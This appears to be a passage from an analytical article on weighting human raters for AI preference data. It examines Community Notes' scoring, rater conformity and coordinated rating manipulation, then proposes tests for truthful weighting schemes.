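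To train a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic selected raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned a small number whose work was very poor. Its paper describes no filtering by agreement. The researchers hoped that a larger, more diverse dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. Anthropic's average crowdworker, at the 63% agreement rate mentioned earlier, would have missed OpenAI's cutoff, although the two companies asked raters about different material.

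OpenAI's test screens raters only once, so a rater who passes and later becomes careless keeps full influence unless someone removes them. Anthropic's bans could respond to later work, but only by removing a rater completely. Both papers describe how the companies built particular datasets in 2022, so they are weak evidence of what either company does now.

### How Community Notes scores a note

In Community Notes, a program on the social network X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. By June 2025, about 1.15 million people had given 133 million ratings to 1.87 million notes. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can study how a reputation system works at this scale. However, the raters judge one note at a time rather than choosing between two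 answers.

At first, Community Notes used a majority rule. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, give the cutoffs: a note was Helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive and Not Helpful if at most 29% were. At the end of February 2022, X replaced this rule with a model that predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

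$$\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is the rater's generosity and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint. The model infers raters' positions from who tends to rate the same notes alike, so X doesn't ask them about their politics. It fits all the numbers together, with penalties that discourage extreme values. X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

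Suppose 17 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and three have a viewpoint of −1. All are equally generous, and $\mu$ is 0.17, the algorithm's estimate from X's real data. Each rater rates two notes Helpful (1) or Not Helpful (0).

| Note | Helpful ratings from the 17 | Helpful ratings from the 3 | Overall share | Helpfulness $i_n$ | Majority rule | Viewpoint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | 0 | 85% | 0.33 | Shown | Not shown |
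| Second | 12 | 3 | 75% | 0.68 | Not shown | Shown |

Without the penalties, the best fit for $i_n$ is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.17, so each side counts for half, however many raters it has. The first note's popularity on one side goes into $f_n$ and doesn't help the note. X's penalties would lower both scores somewhat but wouldn't change either verdict.

New raters are an exception to this balance. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the penalties keep a new rater's estimated viewpoint near zero until that person has submitted enough ratings. New raters therefore look neutral, and ratings from people who look neutral affect a note's helpfulness most.

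### One rater's score

The core version of the model runs twice. The first run uses everyone's ratings. Community Notes then scores the raters, removes those with low scores and runs the model again. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines a rater's score as

$$\frac{s-10h}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of valid ratings, $s$ is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and $h$ is the number of notes the rater called Helpful that other raters overwhelmingly flagged as harassment or abuse.

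Suppose someone on Community Notes has rated 40 notes. Of these, 25 never received enough agreement to become Helpful or Not Helpful, so those ratings can't be right or wrong. Community Notes excludes three more because the notes already had a status when this person rated them, and the rater could have copied it. It also excludes ratings made more than 48 hours after the note was written, because ratings become public at that point, but this rater has none of those. That leaves 12 valid ratings.

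| Valid ratings that matched | Abusive notes rated Helpful | Score | Included in the second run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 9 of 12 | 0 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 7 of 12 | 0 | 0.58 | No |
| 9 of 12 | 1 | −0.08 | No |

The second run ignores all 40 of the rater's ratings if the rater falls below the cutoff of 0.66. The rater in the last row would need 27 matches in a row for their ratings to count again. In Community Notes' scoring code, the penalty is at least 10 and grows with the strength of the consensus that the note is abusive. Raters who also write notes must meet two further standards, including having at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one.

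Community Notes describes this as giving more weight to people with a good record, but the weight takes only two values, so a rater with a score of 0.67 counts as much as one with a perfect score. The system recalculates scores as new ratings arrive, so it repeats the screening instead of adjusting anyone's weight gradually.

The cutoff misclassifies many raters who have few valid ratings. On 12 valid ratings, a rater who matches the final status 75% of the time in the long run has a 16% chance of falling below 0.66, and one who guesses and matches half the time has a 19% chance of passing. The rules require ten ratings in total, but only one has to be valid, and a guesser with one valid rating passes half the time.

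Together, the filters remove most raters. Bertani and colleagues found that of the 12,813 people who rated notes between March and September 2022, only 2,171 (17%) remained in the scored data. Many of those removed may have rated fewer than ten notes. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), separate models for particular topics skip the filter because it would leave them too few ratings to make confident predictions.

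### Who loses influence

No theorem shows that honest ratings maximize this score. A rater who finds a note helpful but expects it to end up Not Helpful gains by rating it Not Helpful. Other agreement scores reward conformity in the same way.

Raters can also avoid the conflict by choosing which notes to rate. Suppose a rater matches the final status on 95% of uncontroversial notes and 40% of contested ones. If the rater's valid ratings are split evenly between the two kinds, the expected score is 0.675, just above the cutoff. Skipping the contested notes raises it to 0.95. A developer can prevent this by assigning comparisons to raters.

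In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of response to Rating Impact, a related score that X introduced in September 2022. The score rises when a person's rating matches a note's final status and falls otherwise, and people need a minimum score to write notes. It doesn't affect whether someone's ratings count, but it rewards the same behavior as the 0.66 cutoff.

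A study of public data from June 2022 to May 2023 estimated raters' viewpoints before and after the change. The share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the center. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between a rater's alignment with a note and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. For raters on the smaller side, the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters.

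These results fit the idea that minority raters began to conform or to avoid contested notes, but the study has no comparable group of raters unaffected by the change. X also relaxed its definition of a Helpful note at about the same time. New raters were joining too, though Alimohammadi and colleagues found that established raters' viewpoints shifted more than newcomers'.

Bertani and colleagues found a similar movement in an earlier period and interpreted it more favorably. They compared the eight months before the February 2022 switch to the viewpoint model with the seven months after it. The estimated viewpoints of raters and notes became less divided, even among people active in both periods. Raters also split less neatly into two opposing camps, although the share of negative relationships between them rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the new model encouraged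 people to judge notes across political lines.

Ratings alone can't show which interpretation is right, because a rater who has become fairer and one who has started hiding a minority view can give the same ratings. Better notes would be evidence that raters had become fairer. Bertani and colleagues had outside evaluators judge 160 notes, with ten evaluators per note. The evaluators found the later notes more helpful on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

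### Manipulation

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings, with the same pattern of activity as the real data. The algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes even when raters were honest and unpolarized.

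They then added bad raters, who rated honestly except for marking down notes good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. Coordinated raters who attacked only notes from one side had to make up about 20% of the total to suppress every helpful note they targeted, and other notes were largely unaffected. Such an attack is easier to detect than an indiscriminate one, because the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to about 1%. When honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate certain kinds of notes, bad raters making up as little as 5% of the total could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

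The rater filter did little to prevent this. It removed almost all the indiscriminate bad raters while they were rare, but once they reached about 12%, they had changed the final statuses so much that their ratings looked accurate. When the bad raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest. Switching the filter off left the error rates largely unchanged.

These thresholds apply to attacks on the whole system. Five percent of X's raters would be nearly 58,000 people. The simulation spreads bad raters evenly across notes, but a real group can target one note with far fewer people.

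Some groups have tried to change a note's status by organizing ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that became Helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note Not Helpful, and after about a day it lost its status. Researchers found at least 20 other such requests from that channel and one other. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the subscribers caused the change, because notes can lose or regain Helpful status whenever new ratings arrive (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026).

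Community Notes has announced another defense, which checks whether a note about to become Helpful scores much lower among randomly sampled raters. This should help against a group that promotes a bad note, but it seems less useful against a group that suppresses a good one, which may never get close to Helpful status.

### Delay and graded weights

Notes take time to appear because they require agreement between people who usually disagree. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a Helpful note. Bertani and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours, while half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. Only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, and divisive posts are even less likely to. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied all 1.9 million notes written by March 2025 in *Community Notes undermoderate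 polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, and conclude that the design itself causes this weakness.

Slow and missing verdicts also limit the information the system has about raters. Truong and colleagues cite 8.3% as the share of notes that become Helpful. Rating a note that never gets a verdict adds nothing to the rater's record, so someone who rates many notes can still have almost no record if most of those notes are divisive.

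Goyal and colleagues propose to speed up the process with graded weights. They multiply the note's helpfulness in X's formula by a number $\rho_u$ for each rater. This number measures how closely the rater's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes once the model has removed the effects of the rater's generosity and viewpoint. A rater with $\rho_u=0$ has no influence on a note's quality score, and X's current model is equivalent to setting $\rho_u=1$ for everyone. On high-traffic notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, this method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of X's model.

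Nobody knows the true quality of those notes, so accuracy here means how soon an estimate settles near the value it would reach with many more ratings. The method may therefore reach the same consensus faster without making it more correct. It still favors raters who agree with the group about quality, though it no longer penalizes them for differences in viewpoint.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model can predict well from their generosity and viewpoint, whether or not they agree with the majority. This reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%. Goyal and colleagues reject this kind of weighting because it can give the most influence to people whose ratings don't reflect a note's quality, such as a partisan who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other. Such ratings are easy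 to predict, so better predictions don't answer their objection.

### Ratings of AI-written notes

Since late 2025, X has let AI accounts write notes, which human volunteers rate along with notes written by people. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counts 27 such accounts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters to compare 1,614 notes by a language model with 1,332 by people.

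X also uses the ratings to give extra abilities to AI writers whose notes consistently win support from people who usually disagree with each other. This selects among models and their outputs but, unlike RLHF or DPO, doesn't by itself retrain any model.

A developer could turn the ratings into training data by pairing two notes on the same post and treating the one with the higher helpfulness score as the preferred answer. A model trained on these pairs would learn to write notes that both sides accept. But different people may have rated the two notes without comparing them directly, so the preference could reflect who rated each note as much as which note is better.

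## Testing a weighting scheme before relying on it

Community Notes shows how real people respond to a simple agreement score. There is less evidence on truthful weight updates, and it comes from recorded football forecasts, simulated raters and radio measurements.

### Football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues used forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest in which people gave probabilities for National Football League games. Each of the two seasons had 267 games. More than 15,000 people took part each season, but the tests used only those who forecast every game, 302 in 2018–19 and 375 in 2019–20. For each pool size, the researchers drew ten random groups and ran every rule 50 times on each group.

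The Weighted-Score Update had almost the same regret as the standard multiplicative rule, and Hedge did better than both. When the system saw only one report per game, the truthful rule did slightly worse than EXP3, but its regret was far below its proven bound.

Every rule received the same recorded forecasts, so the tests show how little accuracy a truthful rule loses when reports are fixed, but not what it gains when people adapt to it. The forecasts may not have been fully honest, because a public leaderboard ranked the most accurate forecasters after every game, and such contests can reward bold predictions. People who forecast all 267 games are also probably more diligent than most paid raters. Since the code and data are public, a researcher could treat each forecast as a belief, replace it with the best report under Hedge, and rerun the comparison.

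### Simulated raters

Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated raters who adapt their reports to the weighting rule. Each of ten raters switched at random between an informed state, with beliefs usually close to the outcome, and a misinformed state, with beliefs on the wrong side of 0.5. Under the standard rule with absolute error, these raters do best by rounding every belief to 0 or 1 when they report it. After 10,000 rounds, the system's total loss was 15–20% higher than the best rater's under that rule and about 2% higher under three truthful rules. After 200,000 rounds, the figures were 14% and 0.3%. Large distortions clearly reduce accuracy, but Hedge with squared error produces much smaller distortions.

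In their 2024 paper, Hao and Duan simulated 5 raters to plot the weights and 100 to plot the regret, with 50 comparisons per round. The most accurate rater kept the largest weight, and average regret fell toward zero under their rule but not under plain averaging or the median. However, they wrote only that the raters' preferences were random numbers between 0 and 1 and that the true labels were random too. If the preferences and labels were unrelated, each rater would have a squared error of about 0.33 and the plain average about 0.25, so averaging would have negative regret in all but the shortest runs. The plot shows positive regret, so the raters must have differed in some way that Hao and Duan don't explain.

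The 2026 paper describes its five-rater simulation more clearly. Hao and Duan set the best rater's reports within 0.1 of the truth and the other four raters' reports about 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 away. The best rater's share of the weight passed 0.9 within 500 rounds, and we calculate that it should have done so near round 190. When the system received only one rater's report per round, the best rater's chance of being selected came close to 0.8 after 2,500 rounds.

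This pool is unusually favorable to weighting. Three of the five raters lean toward the wrong answer every time, so a plain average is about 0.53 from the truth, worse than setting every label to 0.5. The median is about 0.6 from the truth, and a method that follows the majority will learn the wrong answers. Larger simulations used up to 50 raters, but the paper doesn't report those raters' accuracies.

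### How dishonest were the reports given to Hedge?

In the 50-rater simulation, Hedge's average regret stayed above zero, while average regret under the squared-error update fell. Hao and Duan attribute the difference to misreporting, but they don't state what the simulated raters reported to Hedge, either in the experiments section or in any of the nine appendices. In the relevant appendix, they prove only that some dishonest report beats the honest one, without calculating how far apart the two are.

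Both rules used the same step size, 0.083 for 50 raters and 500 rounds. At that step size, a rater who wants a large weight would shift a report by at most about 0.008. The two rules also produce nearly identical weights from identical reports, so their regret should have fallen at about the same rate.

Larger exaggerations wouldn't explain the result either if the 50 raters resembled the five described above. Exaggerating moves the best rater's report from within 0.1 of the truth to the truth itself, while raters who lean the wrong way become more wrong and lose weight faster. Exaggeration would therefore help Hedge find the best rater. Readers can't tell whether the simulated reports were dishonest in some other way or the pool was very different, so the result is weak evidence against Hedge.

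### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on radio data

Hao and Duan also tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to judge whether radio channels were busy or idle. The data came from five software-controlled radios and covered about 500,000 transmissions on four channels. The radios' estimates of whether a channel was busy served as the raters' beliefs. Each of the 20 rounds had 20,000 training items and 5,000 test items.

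The six baselines were Dawid–Skene-style estimation, Hedge, the median, EXP3, a Bayesian estimate of each rater's accuracy, and a recent voting method. Hao and Duan's rules had the highest win rate at every model size, and the median was the best baseline. Hao and Duan also report results for 15 and 25 raters but don't explain how they got that many from five radios.

The voting method comes from *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025), which used it to combine the answers of several language models. It estimates each model's accuracy from past questions and adds a margin for uncertainty, which favors models with short records. It then searches for the weights that make a weighted majority most likely to be right. The paper measures regret against the best way of combining the models, which is harder to match than the best single model. With nine models on school mathematics problems,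 the method reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for a general-purpose learning algorithm.

Their experiments ran for up to 10,000 rounds, used questions with known answers and didn't involve misreporting. Hao and Duan say the method did poorly in their own test because it doesn't filter out strategic reports. That explanation is hard to assess without knowing what the strategic reports were or how Hao and Duan adapted a voting method to probabilities.

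**What the win rate leaves out.** A win rate usually comes from comparing two models' answers side by side. Here it is the share of all test items that the tuned model gets right and the untuned model gets wrong. It ignores items that tuning breaks. Suppose the untuned model is right on 3,000 of 5,000 items:

| Tuned model | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Win rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
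| First | 1,000 | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 1,200 | 900 | 24% | 66% |

The second model has the higher win rate but is much less accurate. A win rate defined this way also can't exceed the untuned model's error rate, 40% in this example, which helps explain why win rates fell slightly for larger versions of GPT-2. Hao and Duan say that tuning with Hedge or Dawid–Skene-style labels made the model worse, but this win rate can't show that because it never falls below zero.

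The 2026 experiments don't include plain averaging as a baseline, although the 2024 paper did. The comparison matters because the weights have little time to change in 20 rounds, and the regret bound is uninformative at that length. For example, if one radio had a squared error of 0.1 and the other four had 0.2, the recommended step size of 0.27 would raise the best radio's share of the weight only from 20% to 30%. The labels would stay close to a plain average, so plain averaging might have trained the model almost as well.

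### What the experiments leave untested

| Experiment | Source of reports | Dishonest reports | Plain average tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughgarden and Schrijvers | Simulation | Best responses to absolute error | No |
| Freeman and colleagues, football | People in a contest | None added | No |
| Hao and Duan, 2024 | Simulation | Not described | Yes |
| Hao and Duan, 2026 simulation | Simulation | Not described | No |
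| Hao and Duan, GPT-2 | Radios | Not described | No |

Each question in these experiments had one correct answer, so the results provide little evidence about matters of taste. None of the experiments included a rater who honestly held a minority view.

None of these studies collected reports from people who had been told that accuracy would determine their weight. The football forecasters knew about a leaderboard, which is a different incentive. The closest evidence is that Community Notes ratings shifted after X introduced Rating Impact, but the shift may have had other causes.

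### Test 1: compute the best report

A developer can check the incentives before recruiting anyone:

1. Choose a belief, such as 0.8, and a set of reports from the other raters.
2. Try every report from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each one, compute the rater's new weight if the signal is 1 and if it is 0, and average the two using the belief.
3. Record the report with the highest average, then repeat for other beliefs and other raters' reports.
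4. Repeat the search for raters who want a larger weight share, and for raters who look several rounds ahead.

The scheme passes if no best report is more than 0.05 from the rater's belief. If beliefs are well calibrated, a shift of up to 0.05 adds at most 0.0025 to a report's expected squared error.

Under Hedge with a learning rate of 0.27, a rater whose true belief is 0.8 and who wants a large weight does best to report about 0.83, so the scheme passes the test. Under a multiplicative update based on absolute error, a rater whose true belief is 0.6 does best to report 1.0, so that scheme fails.

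No weight update passes for every rater who wants to steer the labels, but the search can show how strongly a rater must want to do so before an update fails. With a weight share of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, the squared-error update passes only if moving a label from 0 to 1 is worth no more to the rater than 2.5% of their expected future weight.

### Test 2: add one kind of problem rater at a time

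If a simulation mixes careless, strategic and dissenting raters, a good average result can hide harm to one group. A better test starts each run with the same honest pool, replaces a few raters with raters of one type, and tracks that type's share of the total weight.

Suppose there are ten raters. The honest ones report 0.8 for the answer they think is better and match the reference signal 80% of the time. Three of the ten are then replaced. With the squared-error update, a step size of 0.1 and enough comparisons for errors to stay near their averages, the three start with 30% of the weight and end as follows:

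| The three replaced raters | Mean squared error | Share after 100 rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless: report 0.8 for an answer chosen at random | 0.34 | 6% | Pass |
| Exaggerating: report 1.0 instead of 0.8 | 0.20 | 22% | Pass |
| Selective: lie completely on one comparison in 20 | 0.19 | 24% | Pass |
| Dissenting: honest, but their taste conflicts with the reference on half the comparisons | 0.34 | 6% | Fail |

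**Pass for careless raters:** their share falls by at least half during the planned project.

A scheme passes the test for strategic raters if they end with less weight than honest reporting would have given them and can't reverse a label they target. The second condition is needed because selective liars keep most of their influence. If everyone believes 0.8 on a targeted comparison and the three liars report 0, the label falls to 0.61. It would fall below 0.5 if the liars had more than 37.5% of the total weight, so the same scheme would fail with five coordinated liars at the start of the project. The developer should also try the best reports found in the first test.

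To pass, a weighting scheme must let dissenting raters keep at least 90% of their starting share of the weight on questions of taste. This scheme fails because they lose as much weight as the careless raters.

### Test 3: compare with plain averaging on held-out labels

The developer sets aside comparisons that have trusted labels and never uses them to update the weights. The developer labels each of these comparisons twice, once using the weighted average and once using the plain average.

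**Pass:** the weighted labels have a lower squared error, by at least two standard errors of the difference.

In the pool with three careless raters, if everyone's errors are independent, the plain average has a squared error of 0.147 and the final weights reduce it to 0.117. This reduction varies by about 0.03 from one comparison to the next, so 25 held-out comparisons give a standard error of less than 0.01, and the scheme passes. Tests on real data will usually require more comparisons.

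A useful third baseline removes the three careless raters and averages the other seven equally. Its error is 0.111, slightly lower than with the weights. If repeated questions or test items can identify careless raters, the developer may not need continuous weighting.

This test does not measure fairness to dissenters if the held-out labels reflect the majority's taste. In the pool with three dissenting raters, weighting reduces the error from 0.149 to 0.117, which looks like a success even though those raters have lost most of their influence. For questions of taste, the held-out labels should come from a representative survey and record how people's preferences are split.

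The developer should also train one model on each set of labels and compare the models' accuracy, counting both the errors that training fixes and the new errors it introduces. In the win-rate example, the first model gains a net 1,000 correct answers and the second gains 300.

### Test 4: change the reference signal

The next step is to rerun the simulations with a reference that is sometimes wrong, first at random and then always in the same direction. A developer who plans to use a reward model as the reference should also compare that model with verified outcomes at this stage.

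**Pass:** no group gains weight under one plausible reference and loses it under another.

Random errors have a limited effect in the example. If one signal in ten is wrong, the three careless raters end with 9% of the weight instead of 6%, so the scheme passes the test.

Consistent errors are more serious. In the earlier example, two honest groups disagreed about long answers, and the smaller group gained weight under the external reference but lost it under the trained reward model. That scheme would fail this test, and the developer would need to find out which reference is right before using either to set weights.

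### Test 5: tell real raters about the rule

The simulations assume that raters understand the scheme and know what they want. A small randomized trial can check how real raters behave. The developer tells half the raters that everyone has equal influence, and tells the other half how their accuracy will change their weight. Both groups judge the same comparisons, some factual and some about taste, and the developer applies to each group the rule it was told.

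The weighting scheme passes if the second group's probabilities are at least as well calibrated as the first group's, and if its minority raters vote for their own preferences as often as those in the first group. The developer can identify minority raters beforehand with an unweighted survey.

Suppose each group has 100 raters. Their reports on factual questions are on average 0.25 from 0.5 in the first group and 0.28 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between raters. That difference is just over two standard errors, but the second group's bolder reports could come from taking more care rather than from exaggerating. Calibration helps to distinguish the two. If answers that the second group gives a 0.9 chance of being right are right 90% of the time, the extra confidence is justified. If they are right only 80% of the time, while the first group's are right 90% of the time,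 the scheme has encouraged exaggeration and fails the test.

Suppose that on the taste questions, minority raters choose the answer they preferred in the survey 90% of the time when all raters have equal influence, and 70% of the time when raters are weighted by accuracy. With 30 minority raters in each group and 20 comparisons per rater, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. It would mean that raters had started to hide their preferences, and the scheme would fail even if its factual labels had improved.
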